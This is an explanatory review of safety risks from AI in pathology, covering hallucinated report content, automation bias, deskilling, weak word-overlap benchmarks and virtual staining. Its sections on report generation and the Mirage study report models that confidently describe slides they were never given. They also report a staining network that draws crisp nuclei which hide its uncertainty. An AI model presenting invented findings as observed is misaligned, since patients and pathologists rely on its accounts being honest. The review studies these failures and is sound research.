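# Hallucination, automation bias and loss of skill as safety risks of AI in pathology

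## How AI enters a pathology diagnosis and where it can go wrong

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease, especially cancer, by examining tissue and cells. For more than a century they used glass slides and a microscope. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first slide-scanning system for primary diagnosis, and many laboratories now read some or all of their slides on a screen. Software can also analyse the scanned images. Artificial intelligence (AI) now marks suspicious areas, grades tumours, counts cells and drafts parts of the written report.

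These tools can also harm a diagnosis. A model may produce a finding that is not in the tissue, and a pathologist may accept a wrong output. Over time, pathologists who rely on the software may lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Those who trained with it from the start may never gain that skill.

### One biopsy, from tissue to treatment

For example, a urologist who suspects that a man has prostate cancer takes a set of thin needle cores from his prostate. Laboratory staff fix the tissue, embed it in wax, slice it, lay the slices on glass and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine dyes that make tissue structure visible. A barcode links each slide to the patient's case. AI plays little part in these steps, but the quality of this work limits everything that follows. Li (2026) notes in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence* that debris, air bubbles or surplus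 mounting medium can distort the scan of the slide.

A scanner then photographs the slide tile by tile and stitches the tiles into a whole-slide image, which often has billions of pixels and takes up one to three gigabytes. Someone has to check that the image is sharp and complete, and software has begun to do part of this check. In August, Leica Biosystems (2026) announced FDA clearance of an AI-assisted quality control program. A mistake at this step is hard to catch later because a pathologist who reads only the screen cannot see tissue that the scanner missed.

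The pathologist then looks for cancer in each core and grades any cancer by the architecture of its glands, from Grade Group 1 (the least aggressive) to Grade Group 5. Paige Prostate Detect, which has FDA clearance, helps find the cancer, and other programs propose a grade. In other organs, AI counts mitoses (dividing cells), looks for small metastases in lymph nodes and scores stains for proteins such as HER2, which guides drug treatment in breast cancer. *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* notes that human readers vary on tasks like these. Software can be very good at them. In CAMELYON16, a public contest to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, the best algorithms reached an area under the curve of up to 0.994, according to Li, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of positive from negative cases.

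*Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* forecasts that by 2030 software will sort benign prostate cores from suspicious ones, and that pathologists will verify its markings and focus mostly on ambiguous findings. Whatever the date, this would shift their work from searching towards checking, and much of the worry about these tools stems from that change.

If the H&E slide leaves a question open, the pathologist orders further stains or molecular tests. Some models predict the result of such a test from the H&E image alone, with uneven success. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (Polit, Bahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports areas under the curve of 0.89 to 0.97 for oestrogen receptor status, but 0.70 to 0.90 in most studies of HER2. Other software helps choose which tests to order. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo,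 Tian and colleagues, 2026) outlines an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads the draft report, the patient's history and the laboratory's test menu, then proposes a panel of stains for the pathologist to approve. The paper lists the risk that the proposed panel looks plausible but is wrong.

Then the pathologist writes the report. Ngo and colleagues argue that much, if not most, of the specialty's mental work is done in language. They see roles for language models in summarising old records, proofreading drafts and filling in the synoptic report, a form with fixed fields for items such as tumour type and grade. The danger is that a model may fill in a field with something the pathologist's own narrative does not support. The urologist usually reads the report and not the slide, so a long time can pass before anyone checks a wrong entry against the tissue.

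Treatment depends on what the report says. Urologists often monitor a Grade Group 1 prostate cancer and treat a higher one with surgery or radiation, so an error of one grade can change a patient's treatment. AI programs are also used at this stage to estimate how a cancer will behave, and a pathologist cannot confirm such an estimate by looking at the slide again. HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) describes one for early breast cancer that combines slide images with clinical data. In the data behind the clearance, the program put 68 percent of patients in a low-risk group, and an estimated 95 percent or so of that group were free of distant metastasis at ten years.

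### Tools that classify and tools that generate

A classifier chooses a label from a fixed list. A typical program for prostate biopsies cuts the whole-slide image into small tiles. For each tile, it computes a number for every label on the list (benign, or one of several tumour patterns), then combines the tile results into a result for the core. The number for the chosen label is often used as a confidence score, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right. Counting tools work similarly, but they add up the labelled cells and return a total or a percentage.

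Such a program can call a Grade Group 2 cancer Grade Group 3, or miss the cancer. If a sample contains something that is not on its list, such as a lymphoma in the prostate, the program can assign the nearest available label. It cannot report anything outside the list, which makes its errors fairly easy to count. Anyone with the correct labels can calculate how often it misses cancer and how often it raises a false alarm.

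Generative AI produces new text or images. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* describes its main uses in pathology: assistants that caption slides and draft reports, systems that reason over images together with clinical and molecular data, and synthetic or stain-transformed images. Many of the assistants are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They generate each sentence piece by piece, and each piece is one that is likely given the image and the preceding words. This procedure does not confine the text to what the slide shows. When asked only whether a prostate core contains cancer, such a model may add that the tumour has grown along a nerve, because reports of prostate cancer often mention this.

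If the nerve in that core is free of tumour, the added remark is a hallucination, meaning generated text or image content that the tissue or source document does not support. The breast cancer review gives invented biomarker statuses in reports as another example. Hallucinations can also occur in virtual staining, where a program computes how tissue would look under a stain that nobody applied. The program may colour a nucleus as positive when the real stain would have left it pale. An omission from a draft report can do as much harm, though it is not a hallucination in this sense.

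The two kinds of tool also differ in how much effort they take to check. A coloured outline on a slide directs the pathologist to one spot, and looking there may be enough to check it. A fluent paragraph that ends in a diagnosis takes about as much work to verify as to write. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) gives this difference as one possible explanation for why AI has helped doctors in narrow detection tasks but not, so far, in open-ended diagnosis, and notes that nobody has tested the explanation.

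The older kind of tool is well ahead in clinical use. The authorised products that Ngo and colleagues list detect disease or predict its course, whereas their own text assistants are design sketches. The review of triple-negative breast cancer reports no known generative application with clinical validation for that disease. However, the two kinds of tool are becoming harder to separate as developers connect language models to image tools in systems that plan and carry out several steps. Li cites one such system, SlideSeek, which explores whole slides on its own and reached 80 percent accuracy for the primary diagnosis on a benchmark. In such systems, every later step can build on an early mistake.

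### How a pathologist may respond to a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output more than it merits and to check less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier human factors research to define two kinds of error that this bias produces. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the software labels an inflamed gland as cancer and the pathologist signs out cancer. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a pathologist passes quickly over a core with no markings and overlooks a small tumour.

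A commission error does not by itself show that the software changed the pathologist's mind, since the pathologist might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore look for negative consultations, in which a pathologist changes a correct judgment to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. For example, a pathologist might first read a core as benign, then switch to cancer after the software wrongly labels it as cancer.

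Anchoring is the pull of a number or opinion already seen on the judgment that follows. It matters most for estimates. Before a genetic test, for example, a pathologist often judges what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Researchers can express the pull as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

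Suppose a pathologist first estimates a tumour percentage of 30, the AI gives 50, and the pathologist settles on 45. The pathologist has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, 1 means the pathologist adopted it fully, and a negative value means the pathologist moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero. A weight above zero does not prove an error. Moving towards the AI's estimate is sensible if the AI estimates tumour percentage more accurately than the pathologist, but it becomes a problem when pathologists move just as far towards bad advice as towards good.

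Other harms build up over months or years. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a pathologist who has let software count mitoses for five years may count them poorly when the system is down. Never-skilling is the failure of trainees to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. A resident who has only seen prostate cores with the suspicious glands outlined may never learn to search an unmarked one. For this reason, *Pathology in the artificial intelligence era* recommends that junior pathologists read with AI support but also handle varied and difficult cases on their own. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which clinicians absorb a tool's errors into their later reasoning.

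### Whether the risks compound

These harms could reinforce one another. If a pathologist accepts a model's error and acceptance becomes a habit, they work through fewer cases independently, and the skill that would have exposed the next error weakens. Greengrass describes something similar, called "design inversion", in which support that should protect a clinician from a weakness makes it worse, immediately through over-reliance and over time through lost capability. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* reports that all the interviewees who deliver such technology raised over-reliance and deskilling as concerns. Those concerns are opinions, though, and Greengrass's account is a theory with a plan for testing it.

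Invented numbers can illustrate the hypothesis. Suppose a tool errs in 2 percent of cases and pathologists accept 30 percent of those errors. Six patients in every thousand then get a wrong diagnosis because a pathologist accepted the tool's error. If long reliance on the tool raises the acceptance rate to 60 percent, the figure becomes twelve, although the tool is no worse than before. If the developer also halves the tool's error rate, the figure returns to six, even though pathologists have lost skill. Pathologists also make mistakes without AI, so the total number of wrong diagnoses might fall even if the risks do compound. The tool's errors might also feed back into its training. Li envisages systems that learn from pathologists' corrections, and such a system might reuse an error that the pathologist accepted as a training example.

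The hypothesis is true only if every step in it is true, and the evidence for the steps is uneven. Reader experiments can test whether pathologists accept AI output. Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, which was of colonoscopy. The last step probably has the weakest support, because even a proven drop in unaided performance would not show that the same people had become worse at catching a machine's errors. Regular use of a good tool may also teach pathologists something.

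### What counts as the right answer

To judge whether a model or a pathologist was wrong, researchers need a reference standard, which is the diagnosis that a study treats as true. For many questions in pathology, the only available standard is the opinion of other pathologists, often a consensus of specialists. Li notes that experts may disagree on borderline prostate grades. Some skin lesions are even harder to diagnose. PathAI (2026), which sells pathology software and so has an interest in this point, cites a large 2017 study of moles and melanomas by Elmore and colleagues. In that study, agreement among pathologists and accuracy against a consensus diagnosis were both below 50 percent for the difficult classes of lesion.

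When a pathologist changes a grade from 2 to 3 on the software's advice and the consensus is 2, the study counts the change as an error, though another panel might have chosen 3. Researchers can check the diagnosis more reliably against a molecular test, the whole organ after surgery or the patient's later course, where these exist. Hallucination in reports is sometimes easier to judge, because checking whether the narrative supports a synoptic field means comparing two texts, without having to settle what the tissue shows.

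### How researchers test these risks

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians read the same cases with and without a tool. Comparing each reader's two sets of readings controls for differences in skill between readers. Because readers may remember cases from the first reading, researchers leave a washout period, usually some weeks, before the second. In a crossover design, half the readers start with AI and half without, and then they swap, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

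In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, all readers worked unaided first and then, after a two-week washout, with AI. This order provides an independent judgment against which to identify a negative consultation, but practice may still account for some of any improvement. A pathologist who reads a borderline image twice may also give two different answers without AI, so some apparent negative consultations may be ordinary inconsistency.

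Other questions call for other designs.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the model alone | How often its output matches the reference standard on a given set of cases | What pathologists do with the output |
| Reader study | Whether right or wrong advice changes judgments under controlled conditions | How often this happens in routine work |
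| Randomised trial in patient care | Whether AI support changes detection or patients' outcomes | Harms too rare for the trial's size |
| Before-and-after study | Whether unaided performance changed once AI came into use | Whether AI caused the change |
| External validation of a tool in use | How well it performs outside its developer's own tests | How clinicians respond to it |
| Interviews and surveys | What clinicians expect, fear or believe they have seen | Whether it happens, and how often |

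A good result on the first row is little evidence of good results on the others. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* reports that prostate software detected cancer with high sensitivity, but acknowledges that no pathologist used it during the study, so the results cannot show whether it would make anyone more accurate or faster. Many reader studies include far more AI errors than a working laboratory would encounter, which makes rare errors practical to observe but gives no estimate of how often they occur.

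Sánchez grades claims about medical AI as demonstrated, as a signal (a single study, or a design open to other explanations) or as a hypothesis. The gains in cancer screening count as demonstrated. The evidence that relying on AI harms clinicians' performance counts as a signal at most, perhaps partly because trials are usually large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm.

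## Tests of AI-written pathology reports

Most evidence on hallucination in pathology comes from tests of models alone. Researchers have a fairly good idea of which statements in a draft report to distrust, but they know much less about what happens when a busy pathologist reads the draft.

### How a model turns a slide into a report

*Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (Halici, Cebeci and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical system. A whole-slide image is too large for the model to process at once, so the software first cuts it into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels at four levels of magnification. It discards tiles that are nearly all glass, out of focus, or spoiled by dust or pen marks. If more than 2,500 tiles remain, it keeps a random sample, so it could discard a very small focus of tumour before the model writes the report.

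An image encoder then converts each tile into a list of 1,024 numbers, called features, which summarise the pattern of the tissue. The encoder, UNI, had already learned from more than 100 million tissue tiles, and Halici and colleagues left it unchanged. They trained the text decoder, which writes the report one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For each new token, the decoder draws on the tile features and on the tokens it has already written. Training adjusts the decoder to reduce this loss over many real reports:

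loss = −Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens, tile features)

P is the probability that the decoder gave to the token that came next in the pathologist's report. The loss is small when P is high, whether the decoder based P on the tissue or on the earlier words. For example, the Gleason score adds the grades of the two main gland patterns in a prostate cancer. After "Gleason's score 7 (3+4), grade group", the next token is 2 on any slide, because a 3+4 cancer is Grade Group 2 by definition.

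Much of a pathology report can be predicted without the slide. Tran, Schmidle and colleagues (2025), in *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT*, trained a text-only model on skin pathology reports. It matched about 44 percent of the specialist terms in the original reports. HistoGPT, their model that also uses the slide images, matched about 64 percent.

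This kind of training is particularly weak on numbers because the loss treats them as labels, not quantities. If the true tumour volume is 5 percent, the loss penalises probability placed on "80" no more than probability placed on "10". Early mistakes can also spread, because the decoder continues from the pathologist's words in training but from its own in use. Tran and colleagues note that the first few words roughly fix the outline of the whole report.

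The features may also lack the detail that the text describes. In *Simple Token-Efficient Vision-Language Model for Case-level Pathology Synoptic Report Generation*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) read slides at 5× magnification instead of the usual 20× so that all the slides of one case would fit into a modest computer's memory. This cut the number of image inputs by a factor of up to 64, but they acknowledge that 20× preserves more detail of individual cells. A decoder trained on reports that often describe nuclei could still describe them when its features barely show them.

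Halici and colleagues added a final step to reduce hallucination. The software compares the finished text with the reports in the training set, and if the closest one is similar enough, it uses that report instead. The substituted report was written by a pathologist, but about another patient's tissue. Because this step compares only texts, it cannot detect a wrong diagnosis that is well phrased. The paper includes a serious error of this kind, in which the system reported a grade II invasive breast carcinoma where the pathologist had found only ductal carcinoma in situ, which is still confined to the milk ducts.

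### Statements that no slide can support

Pathologists' reports include information that the H&E slide doesn't show, such as the patient's history and the results of other stains and molecular tests. A model trained on these reports learns to include such statements, but it cannot get their content from the image.

*Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) gives examples of hallucinations by ANTONI-α, a vision-language model. When researchers asked about HER2 on an H&E slide, the model described "a noticeable staining pattern" for the protein, although H&E does not stain HER2. The model also sorted the immune cells in a tumour into CD4+ and CD8+ T cells, which nobody can tell apart without antibody stains.

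Lucassen, van de Luijtgaarden and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Text Preprocessing for Multimodal Representation Learning*, tested whether cleaner training text would prevent this. They used 42,433 slides and 19,636 reports from the university hospital in Utrecht, all of melanocytic skin lesions, which range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Software split each report into short statements, and the researchers made a second version of each report that kept only the statements about cells and tissue on the H&E slides, removing about a third of all words. They trained one model on the full reports and another on the filtered ones.

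A pathologist experienced in skin disease then judged three reports for each of 50 test cases: the original and one from each model. The pathologist had the slides but did not know who or what had written each report.

| Average per report | Model trained on full reports | Model trained on filtered reports | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable statements | 3.0 | 0.0 | not applicable |
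| Factual errors | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Important omissions | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Repeated phrases | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Overall score (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The first row is the paper's main result. Unverifiable statements had been most common in the rarer lesions, at 4.9 per report compared with 1.2 for common moles, probably because pathologists write more about history and extra tests when a case is difficult. After filtering, these statements disappeared. This was largely expected because the second model practised writing only on filtered reports, although the component that links images to text had earlier learned to match slides with full reports.

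Lucassen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that filtering "effectively prevents hallucination". Their own definition of hallucination includes both statements that contradict the source and statements that cannot be verified from it. Filtering removed the unverifiable statements but barely reduced the contradictions. The difference between 1.9 and 1.7 factual errors is small enough to be chance in a sample of 50. Omissions also rose, from 0.2 to 1.0 per report in the rarer lesions. A pathologist who never ordered a molecular test may be puzzled to find an unverifiable result from one in a draft, but has no such cue when the description of the cells is wrong or missing.

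Training on filtered text also made the model worse at finding the full report that belongs to a slide. Hospitals could use these models to search an archive for that report or for similar cases. Among 1,970 test cases, the model trained on full reports ranked the correct full report in its top ten for 27.9 percent of cases, compared with 13.1 percent for the model trained on filtered text. When the search used filtered reports instead, the two models did about equally well (16.4 and 17.6 percent). The loss therefore appears in searches of full reports, which hospital archives normally contain. A developer who wants both search and drafting may need two models.

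One reader, apparently one of the paper's authors, counted all the errors in this study. That reader also found 0.7 factual errors per report in the originals, which other pathologists had written and signed. Lucassen and colleagues attribute these errors to disagreement between observers. If so, some of the "errors" in the models' reports must also be disagreement, and a study with a single reader can't show how many.

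### The REG 2025 challenge

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, an open competition called REG 2025. The organisers collected 10,494 slides with matching reports from hospitals in South Korea, Japan, India, Turkey and Germany. The slides covered seven organs, including breast, prostate and lung. Pathologists rewrote all the reports to one template and removed details the image could not show, such as the exact site of the biopsy. Teams trained models on about 8,500 slide-report pairs, then used them to write reports for two rounds of 1,000 new slides each. Half of the second round's slides came from the German hospital, which had contributed no training data. Twenty-four teams submitted reports.

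The organisers scored each report against the pathologist's version:

score = 0.15 × (ROUGE + BLEU) + 0.4 × KEY + 0.3 × EMB

ROUGE and BLEU measure the words and word sequences that two reports share. KEY is the number of medical keywords that the two reports share, divided by the number that appear in either. EMB uses a language model to estimate how similar the reports are in meaning. A perfect report scores 1. The best team reached 0.849 in the second round, and the average was 0.652.

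Invented numbers were the most striking error. For one prostate biopsy in which cancer made up 5 percent of the tissue, three teams' systems got the cancer type, Gleason score and grade group right but gave the tumour volume as 80 percent. In another case, the overall winner's system gave 90 percent where the reference had 50. That team had blocked every word sequence that never occurs in the training reports, but this does not prevent a wrong number that is common in real reports. The amount of cancer can matter when a urologist decides whether monitoring is safe.

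The three reports that overestimated tumour volume sixteenfold still scored about 0.975. Systems that got the grade wrong in the same biopsy scored about 0.73, and those that found no tumour scored about 0.4. Lee and colleagues take this order as a sign that the score tracks the severity of errors. The order is sensible, but the sizes of the penalties are hard to defend. A gross error in tumour volume lowered the score by only about 0.025, and a report that missed a cancer still scored about 0.4, presumably because it named the right organ and procedure.

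The models also wrote diagnoses more specific than the image supported. Pathologists sometimes leave a category open, for instance by calling a breast lesion "fibroepithelial" when a small sample doesn't settle which of two tumours it is. The models often picked one of the two. They also tended to upgrade atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that falls short of cancer, to ductal carcinoma in situ. The organisers may have unintentionally encouraged this by excluding slides on which the experts found the diagnosis uncertain. They did so to keep the labels clean, but it meant the models saw few examples of pathologists leaving a diagnosis open. The exclusion probably also made the scores higher than the models would achieve in routine work.

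Some of the models' mistakes resembled those that pathologists make. Four models mistook a stomach lymphoma for a poorly differentiated adenocarcinoma, and in another such case two models wrote "small cell carcinoma". Lee and colleagues call this kind of mistake a common pitfall in small stomach biopsies, especially for less experienced pathologists. The pathologists most likely to need help with such a case may therefore also be the most likely to agree with a model's mistake.

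Other errors were ones no pathologist would make. One system, built to choose the organ first and then the diagnosis, labelled a breast lymphoma "prostate lymphoma", which a reader would notice at once. Most models also reported a melanoma in the stomach as chronic gastritis. That error is far more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary benign result.

Lee and colleagues credit several designs with fewer hallucinations, including systems that answer a fixed list of questions about the slide, systems that look up similar past reports before writing, and stepwise systems like the one that produced the "prostate lymphoma". But their paper gives no hallucination rate for any team. The question-based system had the lowest second-round score of the eleven they analysed, and the look-up system did better on rare diseases but worse on common ones.

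### Why word-overlap scores miss dangerous errors

An invented pair of reports shows the problem. Suppose the pathologist writes:

"Breast core biopsy: ductal carcinoma in situ, high grade, with necrosis and no invasion."

A model writes the same sentence without the word "no", so the patient now appears to have invasive cancer. ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE used in REG 2025, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. The pathologist's sentence has 14 words, and all 13 of the model's words appear in it in the same order, so the score is 2 × 13 ÷ 27, or 0.96.

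Another model might write: "High grade DCIS with necrosis in a breast core; the tumour is confined to the ducts." This report is correct, but it shares only four words with the original in the same order, so it scores 2 × 4 ÷ 30, or 0.27, much lower than the dangerous report.

Matching keywords does not solve the problem, because "invasion" appears in both the original and the dangerous version. Lee and colleagues recognise this weakness and added the EMB term partly to deal with negation. But nearly every team had a high EMB score. The lowest-ranked team in the second round matched only 9 percent of the keywords and still had an EMB score of 0.82.

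### Scoring a report without a reference

All these scores also need a pathologist's report for comparison, which a hospital doesn't have when a model writes the first draft. *PathGLS* (Chen, Meng and Su, 2026) proposes a three-part score that uses only the slide and the generated text.

The first, grounding, checks the text against the image. Software extracts the medical terms from the report and, for each term, finds the tile that fits it best:

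grounding = average over all terms of (highest similarity between the term and any tile)

The second part, logic, checks the report for contradictions, such as a description of bland, uniform cells followed by a diagnosis of aggressive cancer. A language model estimates the probability of a contradiction for each pair of statements, and the score averages only the worst pairs so that many harmless sentences don't dilute the effect of one contradiction. For the third part, stability, the software changes the stain colours or adds a false clinical history to the prompt, then measures how much the report changes. In the total score, grounding has a weight of 0.4, and logic and stability have weights of 0.3 each.

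To test PathGLS, the researchers altered the captions of pathology images. When they inserted invented visual content, the grounding part of the score fell by 40.2 percent, from 0.77 to 0.46, while BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, fell by only 2.1 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of PathGLS, because the 40.2 percent is for grounding alone and because RadGraph, an older measure that compares medical terms and their relations, fell by 38.7 percent on the same captions. However, RadGraph needs a reference report.

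Some of the altered captions were also obviously wrong. In one, the outer layer of the skin became "a shimmering, crystalline shield of violet glass". Real models make plausible mistakes, which should be harder to detect. Because grounding takes the best match anywhere on the slide, an invented but ordinary finding may well resemble one of the thousands of tiles. The logic part might flag a report that contains both "in situ" and "invasion", but it has no contradiction to flag when an otherwise coherent report gives the wrong grade.

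Chen and colleagues also compared their score with experts' predefined ranking of error types by severity. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, reached 0.39. A correlation of 0.71 is useful for choosing between models, but it is much weaker support for the paper's other proposal, using the score to decide whether a given report goes to a pathologist for review.

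### What experts found in HistoGPT's reports

Expert review avoids some of these problems, and HistoGPT has had more of it than most systems. Tran and colleagues trained it on 15,129 slides from 6,705 skin patients in Munich. For the first review, they gave the model the correct diagnosis and let it write the rest of the report, as a pathologist who had recognised the disease might do to save typing. Two outside dermatopathologists compared its reports with the originals for 100 cases, without knowing which was which. They saw no difference in about 45 percent of cases and preferred the model's report in about 15 percent, which leaves about 40 percent in which they preferred the original.

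This is a good result for a typing aid, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can diagnose, because the researchers gave it the correct diagnoses. The review therefore did not test whether HistoGPT would write a convincing description to support a wrong diagnosis.

In the second, harder review, HistoGPT worked without help on routine cases from the Mayo Clinic in the United States and from university hospitals in Münster and Nijmegen. Pathologists graded its reports from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (beyond expectation). At the Mayo Clinic, 24 of 25 reports on basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, scored 5. But 15 of 25 reports on inflammatory conditions and tumour-free re-excisions scored 0 or 1, and the reports on both melanomas scored 0.

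HistoGPT tended to diagnose a tumour in re-excision samples that contained none. A re-excision is a second operation to remove any tumour that may remain, and often none does. In a separate test on surgical margins, the model recognised 76 percent of the margins that contained tumour but only 39 percent of the clean ones. Nearly every sample in its training set showed some disease, which may be why it so often reported one.

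The grades varied widely. Pathologists in Nijmegen gave 13 of 50 reports a 3 or higher, while colleagues from Münster and the Mayo Clinic, who graded reports from the same set, gave that mark to 27 and 33. The gap is partly due to differences in treatment guidelines. HistoGPT sometimes named the wrong subtype of basal cell carcinoma, which can be harmless in some countries but serious in the Netherlands, where guidelines recommend different treatment for the superficial subtype.

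According to Tran and colleagues, PathChat, a chat assistant for pathology, accepts only image regions of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a person or another system has to choose the region. Developers have also paired it with TITAN, a model that encodes whole slides. Lucassen and colleagues point out that reports from this combination include molecular test results, the same kind of unsupported statement that Lucassen's team tried to filter out.

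### Descriptions of slides that nobody supplied

A model can also write about a slide it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images, without the images, to leading general models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

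In a further test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose pathology slides without giving it any images, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. "Normal" and a refusal to diagnose were among the most frequent answers, but answers that named a disease outnumbered them. In practice, an image upload can fail unnoticed, and the resulting report would look like any other.

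*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that models invent findings because their training examples always include an image, so they never learn what to do when one is missing. They respond as if they had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question, and people tend to collect images because they show something noteworthy. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the fact that the invented findings show disease too often.

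The same behavior could affect answers when the slide is present. A model's output alone does not show whether it used the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers given with and without one. Asadi and colleagues made a similar comparison on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. They removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the full set to 15.4 percent on the 240 questions that remained.

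That drop slightly overstates the case. The questions have up to five options, so blind guessing should get about 20 percent right. The researchers removed the questions that can be guessed correctly from the text, leaving those on which such a guess misleads. Even so, a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read a slide.

### Summaries of existing reports

Language models can also summarize reports that pathologists have written. An error in the summary is either an omission of something in the source text or an addition of something that isn't there. Cancer patients may have many reports from several hospitals, and LabMedica's *AI Improves Completeness of Complex Cancer Pathology Reports* notes that a missing molecular result can affect the choice of treatment.

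A study in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in April 2026 compared six open models from Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral AI with physicians at summarizing cancer pathology reports. The models can produce more complete summaries than physicians, according to Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports*. The ASCO Post's *LLMs produce comparable complete pathology report summaries* adds that most of the models' summaries were also more similar to the original reports than the physicians' were.

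Completeness is an advantage if the physicians left out genetic findings that matter. Similarity to the original is weaker evidence, because a summary that copies long passages will score well, while a physician's summary that deliberately leaves out old or irrelevant findings will score badly. The measure also has the same weakness as in the breast example, because a summary that changes "mutation not detected" to "mutation detected" remains very similar to its source.

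### Whether a pathologist would catch the error

Lucassen and colleagues write that a pathologist can easily recognise and correct most unverifiable statements. This is plausible for a statement about a molecular test that nobody ordered, but they did not test the claim. Their reader was counting errors, and HistoGPT's reviewers were grading reports. A pathologist who signs out dozens of cases a day reads a draft for a different purpose and probably with less suspicion.

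The harm a model does depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 100 of every 1,000 reports, but an obvious one, such as a diagnosis of "prostate lymphoma" in a breast specimen. If pathologists correct 95 percent of these errors, five remain. A second model makes a serious error in only 20 of every 1,000 reports, but a plausible one, such as upgrading a lesion by one step. If pathologists correct half of these, ten remain. The second model would do more harm even though it would score better on every test described above.

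Researchers could measure the missing percentages by planting known errors in draft reports and having pathologists sign them out under ordinary time pressure. None of the slide-to-report studies above did this.

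## Tests of computed stains and generated tissue images

A pathologist who doubts a sentence in a draft report can check it against the slide, but this check is weaker when software has also computed the image of the slide. Most tests of such software assess whether its images look right, and only a few small studies compare the diagnoses pathologists make from computed and chemical stains.

### Why laboratories want computed stains

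Virtual staining usually starts with unstained tissue, which is nearly transparent but glows faintly under ultraviolet light (autofluorescence). A microscope records the glow, and a neural network turns the recording into an image that looks like H&E. Stain conversion starts from a real stain, often H&E, and computes what a different stain would show. Image restoration sharpens a blurred scan or adds detail to one made at low magnification. The tests below concern stains, but restoration software trained by the same methods can add false detail in the same way.

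Computed stains could save time and tissue. In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) write that chemical H&E staining takes 30 to 60 minutes on an automated machine, and a thorough quality check can take another hour. Their network computes one field of view, a small square of the slide, in about three thousandths of a second. Special stains cause longer delays because pathologists order them after seeing the H&E slide. *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* notes that software can compute several stains from a single unstained section, which leaves more of a small biopsy for genetic tests.

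A chemical HER2 stain measures the HER2 protein with antibodies that attach to it. Software that computes a HER2 stain from an H&E image only predicts what the chemical stain would show, but displays the prediction in the same colours. If two tumours look identical under H&E but differ in HER2, at least one of the computed stains will be wrong.

### How training can reward invented tissue

Many of these systems are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks. The generator computes the stained image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image shows a real stain. Huang and colleagues trained their generator to reduce this loss:

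loss = pixel error + 0.05 × structural error + 0.01 × roughness + 0.01 × (−log D)

The first two terms compare the computed image with the real stain of the same tissue. Roughness is the total difference between neighbouring pixels. D is the discriminator's probability that the computed image is real, so the last term shrinks as the image becomes more convincing.

Suppose an unstained image contains a smudge of a kind that turns out to be a cell nucleus six times in ten. A network trained only to minimise squared pixel error would draw something pale, 60 percent of the way to a nucleus, which would show the pathologist that something was uncertain. Real stains don't look like that, so a discriminator would classify the image as computed, and the generator would be penalised. The generator can reduce that penalty by drawing a crisp nucleus every time, which is wrong four times in ten and hides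 the uncertainty.

Comparison with a real stain limits such inventions, but it requires paired images of the same tissue before and after staining. Huang and colleagues photographed unstained sections, had them stained, photographed them again and aligned the two images to the pixel. Pairs are harder to obtain for stain conversion because the section already carries a stain. Laboratories can stain a neighbouring slice, but some of its cells are different. SmartX's *Generative AI for misalignment-resistant virtual staining to accelerate histopathology workflows* (2026) describes a method that tolerates imperfect pairs by separating alignment from image generation. Developers can also compute both stains from one unstained section, which gives perfect pairs. However, *Virtual stain transfer in histology via cascaded deep neural networks* (2022) warns that the network then learns from computed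 images and may pick up their flaws.

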